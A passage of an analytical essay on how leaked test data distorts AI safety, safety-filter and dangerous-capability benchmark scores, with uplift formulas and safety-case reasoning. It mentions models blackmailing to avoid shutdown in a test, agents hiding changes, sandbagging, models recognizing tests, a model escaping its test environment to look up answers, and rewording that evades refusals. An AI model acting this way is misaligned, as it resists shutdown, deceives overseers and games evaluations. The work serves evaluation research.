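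A test score sometimes moves in the opposite direction from ability. Schaeffer and colleagues gave small contaminated models further training on MATH's official practice problems, then measured how well they predicted the text of solutions, not how often they solved problems. Models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions because they were forgetting what they had memorized. But in 14 of 17 conditions, the same kind of training improved their predictions on altered problems they had never seen.

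Developers rely on trends for early warning. According to Barnett and Thiergart, they test for simpler "precursor" abilities and assume that these will appear well before the dangerous ones. Leaked answers to a precursor test would make the warning come too early, and a small token budget would make it come too late. If both errors are present and nobody knows how large each one is, developers can't tell how much time they have left to prepare.

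## Safety scores when the model has seen the test

The safety reviewer in the coding example wants to know whether the model's code will be free of security holes when nobody checks it. A model that can write secure code may still often fail to do so, so the reviewer needs a measure of how the model tends to behave. Most safety tests measure such tendencies. A typical test scores the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTIER*, a test of refusals in biology, that such tests measure whether a model responds, not what knowledge it contains.

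An inflated safety score makes a model look safer than it is. Refusals are easy to learn because the right response to every prompt in a refusal test is much the same, whereas a model has to store a page of mathematics to memorize the solution to a competition problem.

### How the test gets into safety training

In safety training, developers give a model many harmful requests together with the responses they want. Published safety tests are a convenient source of such requests. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that test data may leak into this training and make the tests ineffective. The test's prompts alone are enough to cause this, because the developers supply the responses themselves. The model learns to refuse those prompts, and its score rises whether or not its behaviour changes on other requests.

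Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) published 440 harmful requests on 44 topics in *SORRY-Bench*, a refusal test, and warned that developers might include them in training, perhaps by accident. They weren't sure whether this would become as serious a problem as it was for tests of ability, but they suggested a private set of prompts as a remedy. Marshall and colleagues have since kept some of BioTIER's prompts private for this purpose. If a model refuses the shared prompts far more often than the private ones, it has probably learned the test.

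This check only works if the private prompts differ enough from the shared ones. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. More than 45% of the requests were nearly identical to another in the set by a strict measure of similarity. By a looser measure, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of GSM8K's mathematics problems. A developer who trained on half of AdvBench and tested on the other half would be testing largely on near copies of the training requests.

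*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a safety patch for models that users have trained further, also splits its benchmarks, using about 60% of each one's prompts to build the patch and the rest to score it. The paper says that the result measures generalization within the same tests, not transfer to other kinds of prompt. Someone who reads only that the prompts were "held-out" could easily miss this limit.

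### Published prompts and new ones

A model that has merely learned the published prompts should refuse less often when someone rewords the requests. Golchin and Wetter found that ten models complied with an average of 3.9% of AdvBench's requests as published, but with 87.5% after the researchers removed the openly harmful language while keeping the intent.

This doesn't show that the models had memorized AdvBench. They may just refuse prompts that contain alarming words, a response they could have learned from any safety data. SORRY-Bench provides a rough check, because only 26 of its 440 prompts were identical to ones in the earlier datasets it drew on. Rewording still changed the results. When Xie and colleagues added technical terms, all eight models they tested complied more often, by 8 to 19 percentage points. When they turned commands into questions, six complied less often, by up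 to 13 points. So a drop after rewording is weak evidence of leakage. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on the score, because a model that reacts only to alarming words is no safer against politely worded requests than one that has memorized the test.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, wrote new prompts instead of rewording old ones. Their program generated harmful requests from records of real incidents involving AI, and another model judged whether each response was safe. These are the results for half of the 14 models they list:

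| Model | Published safety tests | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

Five models with at least 93% on the published tests scored below 70% on the new prompts, while five of the 14 held steady or improved. Part of the drop is by design, because Deniz and colleagues selected difficult prompts on which models disagreed. They don't attribute the drop to leakage. The published score averages seven refusal tests and two tests for harmful language in the model's output, and the two kinds of test rank models differently. When only the refusal tests are counted, about five in six pairs of models came out in the same order on the old and new prompts. As with ImageNet, the ranking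 held up better than the scores, but the reviewer needs the score itself.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested safety filters, separate models that screen requests before a chatbot answers them. The best filter, Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the filter's training data.

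However, the two sets have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, and most filters let nearly all of those through. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. The last two columns below estimate the results on harmful prompts alone, based on Young's totals and the assumption that each filter handled the 10 harmless new prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general.

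| Filter | Public prompts, correct | New prompts, correct | Public harmful prompts blocked | New harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears when harmless prompts are excluded. It was poor at blocking harmful prompts, whether public or new, and the harmless ones had raised its public score. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but its cause is uncertain. The public prompts mostly ask for harmful things directly, while the new ones hide the harm behind a plausible professional reason. Young accepts that this difference could explain the gap without any leakage.

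### Training on look-alikes of a safety test

Unlike these comparisons, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the models had trained on. Its test, developed at Anthropic, puts a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The models had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the test, so they can't have learned about it during that stage.

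The researchers generated tens of thousands of situations similar in structure to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in those situations. With about 10,000 examples, the model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment that the researchers had kept separate. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

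They also tried different training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This lowered the rate on the test just as much with a small fraction of the text, and it did improve results on the broader assessment. So two models can have the same excellent score even though only one has become safer in general.

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the look-alikes. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike the training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the look-alikes. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. In a later post, Anthropic described new simulated settings in which AI agents still behaved harmfully, such as by altering records and hiding a change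 to a program.

It isn't clear how far any safety training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues got good results from documents about the principles Claude should follow and from stories about AIs that behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved AI changed a model's behaviour on tests close to those documents, but made no visible difference on tests where the model acted as an agent. Even deliberate attempts to teach general good behaviour have had mixed results, so nobody should assume that a model generalizes from a few hundred test prompts that happened to be in its training data.

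### When a learned refusal protects people

Harmful prompts circulate online and some people copy them, so a model that has learned to refuse a circulating prompt from a test is safer against everyone who copies it. Xie and colleagues mention jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that a user only has to paste in. Many of the public prompts in Young's study were jailbreaks that researchers had collected from real use. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak.

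On this view, a safety score works like the buyer's score, and the value of learned refusals depends on how often the same requests recur. Similarly, Young recommends the filter Qwen3Guard against known attacks and Granite-Guardian against new ones. By the estimates in the table, Qwen3Guard would block more harmful requests than Granite-Guardian if more than about three in ten resembled the public prompts.

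But this calculation treats the mix of requests as fixed, and an attacker can change it. An attacker who gets a refusal will try something else and keep whatever works, so the share of their requests that repeat the training data is zero or soon will be. Even a model's average performance on new requests overstates its safety against attackers, because they look for the requests on which it does worst. Golchin and Wetter point out that real attackers rarely state their intentions as openly as the test prompts do, so many of them would avoid the learned refusals without trying.

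Suppose that 90% of a test's prompts were in a model's safety training. The model refuses 99% of those and 80% of new requests, so it scores about 97%. An attacker who tries ten different new requests has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer if the outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, since a model that refuses one request may refuse the next for the same reason, but an attacker also learns from each refusal. A reviewer could infer almost nothing about this risk from the 97% score.

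Attackers can also choose which model to use. BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. In tests of 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts on average, while DeepSeek-V3.1 alone would answer 379. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or useful, so the results measure access to information, not harm. Still, a strict model gives limited protection when an equally capable permissive one is available.

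Most users are not attackers, and for them the average does matter. A person in distress who asks about self-harm isn't choosing words to get past a safeguard, and a programmer who asks for a login page isn't wording the request to produce a security hole. Learned responses help these people just as recall helps the buyer. Xie and colleagues designed SORRY-Bench for a case between ordinary users and attackers: the average person with bad intentions, who might reword a request in simple ways but would not use an elaborate attack.

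In the reviewer's case, both measures matter. The average rate of security holes determines how many end up in the firm's software, but anyone who attacks that software will search for holes, and one may be enough. A model that has memorized secure solutions to common exercises will produce fewer holes in routine code, which is a benefit, but the reviewer still has to worry about unusual code for which the model had no memorized solution.

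### Needless refusals

A model could get a perfect score on SORRY-Bench by refusing everything, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, so testers also check whether models answer harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes two such tests. XSTest includes prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that seem toxic, covering many types of hazard.

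If these harmless prompts enter safety training, the model learns to answer them and the test no longer reveals needless refusals. The model might explain how to kill a Python process but refuse a programmer who asks how to kill orphaned children, which is also a standard question about running programs. Training on harmful prompts can instead make the score too low. XSTest pairs its harmless prompts with similar-looking harmful ones, and a model that has learned to refuse the harmful prompt may also refuse the harmless one.

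Researchers train on such prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses 1,200 OR-Bench prompts as a starting point for its training data. It takes the right precaution of measuring needless refusals with five other tests, including XSTest. But anyone who later ran OR-Bench on the resulting model would get an inflated score and would have to read the paper to find out why.

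For tests of whether a model refuses harmless questions, the average over ordinary use is the right measure, because nobody gains by searching for such refusals. The buyer's formula applies, with a helpful answer counted as a success. The recurrence share is probably small, because testers write many of these prompts to look dangerous and few users would type them. If so, nearly all of the score's inflation is error.

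Deniz and colleagues also compared published and new prompts of this kind. All 14 models did better on the new prompts, by 0.6 to 14.9 points, whereas models that had memorized the published ones should have done worse. This is some evidence against serious inflation, but it isn't conclusive. The new prompts may have been easier, which could hide inflation in the scores on the published ones.

Inflated scores are most misleading when both the harmful and the harmless test prompts have leaked. Safety training often makes models refuse too much, and testers rely on pairing the two kinds of prompts to detect this trade-off. In BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of correct refusals but answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly about topics close to the dangerous ones. A model that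 had memorized both sets could score nearly 100% on each and appear to have avoided the trade-off, even if it had not improved at telling other harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Remembering a test and recognizing one

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before. It could recognize a test from an artificial scenario or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) mention experiments that compare models' behaviour with and without monitoring, and caution that claims about models recognizing tests depend on the exact conditions of each experiment. Whether a model recognizes a test or remembers it, testers can't infer from its good behaviour there that it will behave well in use, but the two problems need different remedies. New prompts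 remove the advantage of remembering old ones, but they don't help if the model can tell that they are a test too. Testers then need tests that look like ordinary use, or observations of ordinary use itself.

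## Dangerous-capability scores when the answers are in the training data

The official in the coding example has to judge whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. A low score on a test of hacking skill might support the claim that the model lacks this ability, while a high score might support the claim that it has crossed a threshold at which its developer promised extra precautions. The official may also want to know about uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do with other available sources. Memorized answers rarely undermine a claim that the model lacks the ability, but they can make it appear to have crossed a threshold when it hasn't. Their effect on uplift is harder to work out, because dangerous instructions are still dangerous if the model has only memorized them.

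### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could write one for cyberattacks. Their argument rests on inability, which means that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. In simplified form, it runs:

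1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because it can't enable any of the attacks on a list of scenarios.
2. In one scenario, the model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system, are a good stand-in for this scenario.
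4. The model does not score above the apprentice's level on these exercises.
5. The testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the scenario requires.

A low score is the evidence for step 4. The other steps need other evidence, such as expert opinion, experiments with human participants and records of how the testers worked. Developers can start with the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can write tests for unforeseen kinds of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release for them.

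Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason a claim might be wrong despite the evidence for it. A developer under commercial pressure might choose exercises its model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines skills. Outsiders may know better ways to prompt or equip the model and keep them secret, and a hostile government might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. A model could also underperform deliberately, in which case a low score would understate its ability. To allow for secret methods and private data, Goemans and colleagues suggest a conservative threshold.

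These defeaters all make a low score less reassuring. None of them concerns leaked answers, which is reasonable because leaks normally raise a score. But a leak can still weaken the argument in two indirect ways.

Published solutions can raise the human baseline. Testers need to know how well an apprentice would do on the exercises with only internet search, and apprentices may find the solutions online. Suppose apprentices solve 30% of new exercises but 50% of exercises with published solutions. A model that can solve 40% of new exercises, and has memorized few of the published solutions, might score 42% on a test whose solutions are published. It would appear weaker than an apprentice, even though it would do better against a new target.

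A leak can also hide poor elicitation. Goemans and colleagues want testers to refine the prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a separate set of development tasks until they no longer see failures unrelated to the model's ability. If the model has memorized the solutions to those tasks, it may succeed even with poor tools. The testers will then stop refining too early, and the model's score on the real test will be too low.

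The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities later. If an argument needs five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. Being certain of one of them, such as the low score, would raise this to 81%.

### False alarms

Crossing a threshold can lead to restrictions on who may use a model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that OpenAI placed in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI gives access only to organizations it has approved after reviewing their purpose, governance and security, partly because it trained the model not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology. If a model got this rating only because it had memorized test answers, a vaccine laboratory would go through these checks unnecessarily.

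Sometimes a developer adds precautions without claiming that its model has crossed the threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, discusses Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons, and applied them because it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. Under a rule like this, leaked answers can lead to restrictions by raising the score just enough that the developer can no longer rule out the capability, even if the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

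Inflated scores err on the side of caution, but too much caution has its own risks. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a developer whose model already has a dangerous ability. The developer argues that safeguards keep the risk low, but the risk estimate depends on highly uncertain numbers. Conservative choices can allow for this uncertainty, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Scores inflated by leaked answers would have the same effect, though the paper is not about leaked answers.

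Suppose a test flags 95% of the models that are above the threshold, and leaked answers increase the share of harmless models it flags from 5% to 30%. The table shows how quickly false alarms can outnumber true ones among 1,000 models. The numbers are illustrative.

| Models really above the threshold | Harmless models flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
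| 10% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10% | 30% | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| 50% | 30% | 475 | 150 | 76% |

The contaminated test catches as many dangerous models as a clean one, but when dangerous models are rare, nearly three in four of its alarms are false. The alarms become more reliable as models improve and more of them cross the threshold, but by then developers and officials may have learned to ignore them.

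Inflation is also worse than a deliberate safety margin because its size is unknown and differs between models, whereas a developer can choose the size of a margin, publish it and apply it to every model. A model that would score 50 on a clean test but gains 12 points from leaked answers exceeds the earlier cut-off of 60, while a model that scores 58 without any leaked answers does not. The rule would then restrict the weaker model and leave the more capable one unrestricted, where anyone planning an attack could use it.

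Developers can limit these drawbacks by treating a high score as a reason for temporary precautions and then testing the model again on new tasks. Anthropic described its measures for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". Waiting for the new results is especially sensible before a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run it), because a false alarm would delay the release by a few weeks, but a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public.

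### Memorized hazards and public knowledge

If a model can give someone instructions for something dangerous, they can misuse those instructions whether the model memorized them or worked them out. This suggests that a score on hazardous questions needs no correction for memorized answers. However, a high score exaggerates what the model adds if the same instructions are on the first page of search results, because the person could have found them without the model.

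Both points are right, and a definition of uplift shows how they fit together. Clymer and colleagues define it as a difference in expected harm:

uplift = risk with the AI model − risk without it

Each risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success. The chance of success depends on how much time a person puts in. When a text is easy to find, the model mainly saves the time spent looking for it. For example, someone who works on an attack for 100 days might have a 1% chance of success, with each further day adding 0.02 percentage points. If the model recites a text that would have taken three days to find, the chance rises to 1.06%. If it solves a technical problem that would have taken 50 days, the chance doubles to 2%.

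The same reasoning applies to a single question. Let *m* be the chance that the model gives the right answer, and *q* the chance that the person would have found it anyway. If the two are independent, the person gets the answer with probability *q + m(1 − q)* with the model and *q* without it, so:

uplift on the question = m(1 − q)

Here are three invented cases:

| Question | m | q | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
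| A fact found in many textbooks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 points |
| A fact from one obscure source, which the model has memorized | 0.80 | 0.30 | 56 points |
| A laboratory problem with no published answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 45 points |

Memorized answers count in full towards *m*. They often add little because developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where people can also find the answers, but the second row shows an exception. A public text can be hard to find because it is in an old archive or a foreign language, or because a novice wouldn't know what to search for. Its owner may also have taken it down after a developer copied it. An auditor who finds the answers in the training data therefore knows that the model may be reciting them, but not how much the recitation would help anyone.

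Averages over a whole test can mislead too, because facts that appear on many web pages are easy to find and easy for a model to memorize. In an extreme case, the model and the person can answer the same half of the questions and neither can answer the rest. *m* and *q* then both average 0.5, which gives an estimated uplift of 25 points, but the true uplift is zero.

Testers can estimate *q* by giving the same tasks to people who have only internet search and comparing their scores with those of people who also have the model. Ho and Berg describe such a trial for Claude Opus 4, in which the internet-only group scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that score, which would be 125%. That threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range, so readers could not interpret the result.

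If solutions to the tasks in these trials are online, people in the internet-only group will find some of them, and the measured uplift will be small. That result is accurate if real attackers' problems also have published solutions, but too low if they don't.

### Textbook questions and laboratory problems

In mid-2025, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, by Ho and Berg's count. Two of the most common question sets were WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) and VCT (Virology Capabilities Test), which differ in how much recall can help.

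WMDP includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think that many of them resemble textbook quiz questions, possibly because the test's makers wanted it for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. VCT's questions are about why virology experiments go wrong, and they often include images. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up by experience and rarely write down. VCT's makers tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet, and expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP about real danger.

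In the formula, *q* is high for a typical WMDP question and low for a typical VCT question. A model that does well on WMDP because it has memorized textbooks gives a person little that the textbooks would not. A leak of VCT's answers would do more damage to the test, because it would then measure recall instead of problem-solving. An attacker would gain almost nothing from that recall unless the same problems came up in their work.

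ProtocolQA, another common test, asks a model to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. A model that remembers the original protocol may notice the error by comparison. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could just look up the correct version, which makes it unclear what the test measures.

The best models now do far better on VCT than the experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio, which created the test, left out any questions the model refused, so the score measures what the model knows, not what a user could get from it despite its safeguards. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that makes shortcuts harder. This suggests that shortcuts contributed little to the first score, unless the updated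 questions are easier. Scores have risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, SecureBio reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 got 52.0% on the 322 questions, more than any of the experts who took the test.

With *m* at 0.61 and *q* at 0.22, the formula gives an uplift of about 48 points on such questions for an expert with internet access. The uplift would be 39 points if the model could answer everything the expert could. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes the expert can tell which answers to trust. A novice would have a lower *q* but might be less able to act on a correct answer.

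So a developer can no longer base an inability argument for such a model on VCT. This doesn't mean the model could guide an amateur to a working weapon. Ho and Berg consider a low score on these tests a good sign but a high score highly ambiguous. Written tests don't measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. In 2025, Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified.

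Help with recalling facts and help with troubleshooting can have very different effects on a project's chance of success. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. Eight are routine, with a 90% chance of success each, and two are hard, with a 10% chance each, so the whole project has a 0.4% chance. If recalled facts raise the routine steps to 99%, the project's chance rises to 0.9%. If help with troubleshooting instead raises the two hard steps to 50%, the project's chance rises to about 11%. A test made up mostly of questions about the routine steps could give a very high score to a model that provides only the smaller improvement.

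### Unpublished tests

Developers have responded to leaks by testing models on unpublished material. For TroubleshootingBench, described in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory protocols that they had used. They wrote three questions about each, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. OpenAI's other tests of biological risk include unpublished questions that it created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and virology questions that SecureBio supplied and kept private. In another test, which uses unpublished data from protein-binding experiments, the model has to identify which of five similar proteins binds to the target.

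Tests with unpublished answers give better evidence about both ability and uplift. If an answer has never been published, the model can't have memorized it from the web, and a person can't look it up, so *q* is low too.

An unpublished test can still be contaminated. OpenAI writes that the data for Labwork Bench, a test of useful laboratory skills, is proprietary and "thus uncontaminated", but proprietary data can have near copies in public sources. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists could adapt published protocols if they significantly altered at least several steps, so the unaltered steps may be in the training data. However, the questions are about the mistakes and their solutions, which are new.

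Repeated use could also leak a private test's questions, if records of the runs got into later training data. OpenAI already used the Gryphon Scientific questions in its April 2025 report on its o3 model, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still lists a test with the same name. Testing on very recent results is safer. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's Bio-Probe has models predict the outcomes of experiments that seven academics carried out in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. There are only 21 results, though, so luck could affect the score considerably.

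The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't examine it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, tries to address this with 28 criteria for a developer's report on a model. The report should state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. It should also give at least one sample question with an answer. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

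In one of their model answers, an imaginary developer counts a score below 60% as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, because novices reach 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. The developer treats a score of 60% or more as only some evidence for the ability and as a reason for further testing. Contamination is another reason to read the scores this way, since leaked answers could explain a high score but not a low one.

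The checklist that summarizes STREAM has no item on contamination. A report could meet every item without stating whether the questions were public or whether anyone had searched the training data for them. McCaslin and colleagues intend the standard to measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, but a reader needs this information to interpret a high score. The system of outside statements could provide it, because an independent body could compare a private test with the training data without making either public.

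Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. None of the developers gave a sample question or said what result would disprove their conclusions. The Claude report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether these required a model to retrieve facts or to reason and plan, so they couldn't judge how much a memorized answer would matter. Reed and colleagues accept that publishing test material can contaminate later models, but argue that releasing a single example preserves many of the benefits of a private test.

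They also found that in one case the test's format hid a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of VCT in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio had the models select every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Someone checking whether a model had crossed a capability threshold would have seen no change in the single-answer scores.

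### Removing the hazard from the training data

A developer can also leave the test as it is and remove hazardous material from the training data. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

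The 9.5-point drop could mean that the model lost ability or only that it lost memorized answers. Descriptions of real flaws are often published after the flaws are fixed, so the removed material may have included descriptions of flaws used in the test. If it did, the uncut version may have recalled some of its solutions, and the released version may be just as good at attacking an unfamiliar program. If the material taught general methods of attack, the released version should be worse at attacking unfamiliar programs too. The total scores are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

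Recall is at least plausible, since K3.1 Pro wrote out grading rules it had not been shown for some Terminal-Bench tasks. In August 2026, its predecessor, K3, got a benchmark's answers another way, by escaping from a test's closed environment and looking for them online. Removing material from the training data does not prevent that.

Moonshot could test which explanation is right by dividing the tasks according to whether the removed material described the flaw. If it described the flaw in half the tasks and removing it affected only recall, the score should fall by 19 points on that half and not change on the other. If removing it reduced general ability, scores should fall on both halves. A test on flaws discovered after both versions had finished training would be better still, because neither could have memorized them.

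Outside tests don't settle the question either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested K3 on 41 flaws found in part of the Chrome browser after 2023. K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of China's GLM-5.2. However, K3 is the earlier model, and its training data may well include descriptions of flaws found in 2024 or later.

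The two explanations have different consequences for safety. If the model lost only memorized descriptions of known flaws, an attacker can find the same descriptions online and paste them into the prompt. The cuts would then have lowered the score without making the model much safer. A loss of general ability would be harder to reverse, but anyone with the weights could still train the model on the missing material. In either case, the released model is still much better at hacking than K3, which solved 33.3% of the tasks. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

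Uplift depends on what else is available to an attacker, including other models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If those scores are right, K3.1 Pro adds little for an attacker who already has the DeepSeek model. But every developer can make this argument about the model released just before its own. A series of open models, each only a few points better than the last, could greatly increase what attackers can do without any single release showing much uplift.

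## The case for rejecting every score with leaked answers

When an exam paper leaks, the board usually cancels the results without trying to work out how many marks each candidate gained from the leak, or whether the marks would still predict something useful. The strict view of contamination applies the same rule to benchmarks, so nobody should use a score for any purpose once the answers have leaked.

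Judging each claim separately is harder than rejecting every score with leaked answers, because people have to know roughly how much leaked, use the score only for the claim it supports, and settle on that claim before they learn of the leak. A supporter of the strict view can argue that people rarely do any of this, so the simpler rule would prevent more mistakes than it caused.

### When outsiders don't know how much leaked

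A model's developers are best placed to measure a leak because they have the training data, but they also benefit from a high score. Outsiders usually have only the score. If the leak could have inflated it by 0 to 30 points, a model that scores 80% might deserve only 50%, and supporters of the strict view see no reason to use such a score at all.

Developers could answer this by reporting clean and contaminated items separately. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, use a measure called estimated performance gain:

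estimated performance gain = score on the whole test − score on its clean items

Suppose 200 of the coding test's 500 items have leaked. If the model gets 80% on the whole test and 74% on the 300 clean items, the estimated inflation, *cg* in the buyer's formula, is 6 points. This estimate is correct if the clean and leaked items are equally difficult and the leak hasn't helped with the clean ones.

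The measure needs a rule for deciding which items have leaked. Singh and colleagues compared four rules, all of which look for strings of text that a test item shares with the training data. They tested these rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training text they could search, namely four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). An item counted as leaked if its overlap exceeded a cut-off. For each model and benchmark, they chose the cut-off that made the gain largest relative to its statistical error.

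The largest Llama model gained an estimated 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 points on HumanEval, and at least 10 points on three other benchmarks. The Pythia models gained less, roughly 2 to 8 points. No model gained measurably on three of the 13 benchmarks, although up to about half the items in two of those three overlapped with the training text.

The share of items flagged as leaked depended heavily on the rule. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, searching for shared strings of 8 tokens flagged 68% of the items, while searching for strings of 10 tokens flagged 34%. Singh and colleagues think that several developers reported negligible effects from contamination because their rules missed too many leaked items or flagged too many harmless ones.

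Singh and colleagues' estimates may be too high. Choosing the cut-off with the clearest gain favours chance differences, and the items that turn up in training data may be easier than the rest. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Retraining the model without the leaked items would be a firmer test, but it is expensive.

The method fails when nearly all the items have leaked, because the clean subset is then too small to give a reliable score. The standard error of the clean score is roughly σ/√N, where σ measures how much results vary between items and N is the number of clean items. For a model that scores 80%, σ is 0.4. With 300 clean items, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 6-point gain is probably real. With 10 clean items, it is nearly 13 points, and even a 15-point gain could be luck. If every item has leaked, there is no clean score to subtract. The method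 tends to fail on popular benchmarks, where people need it most, because those are the most likely to have leaked almost completely.

It also misses inflation that spreads to the clean items, as happened when Olmo 3 trained on half of the MuSR mysteries and improved just as much on the other half.

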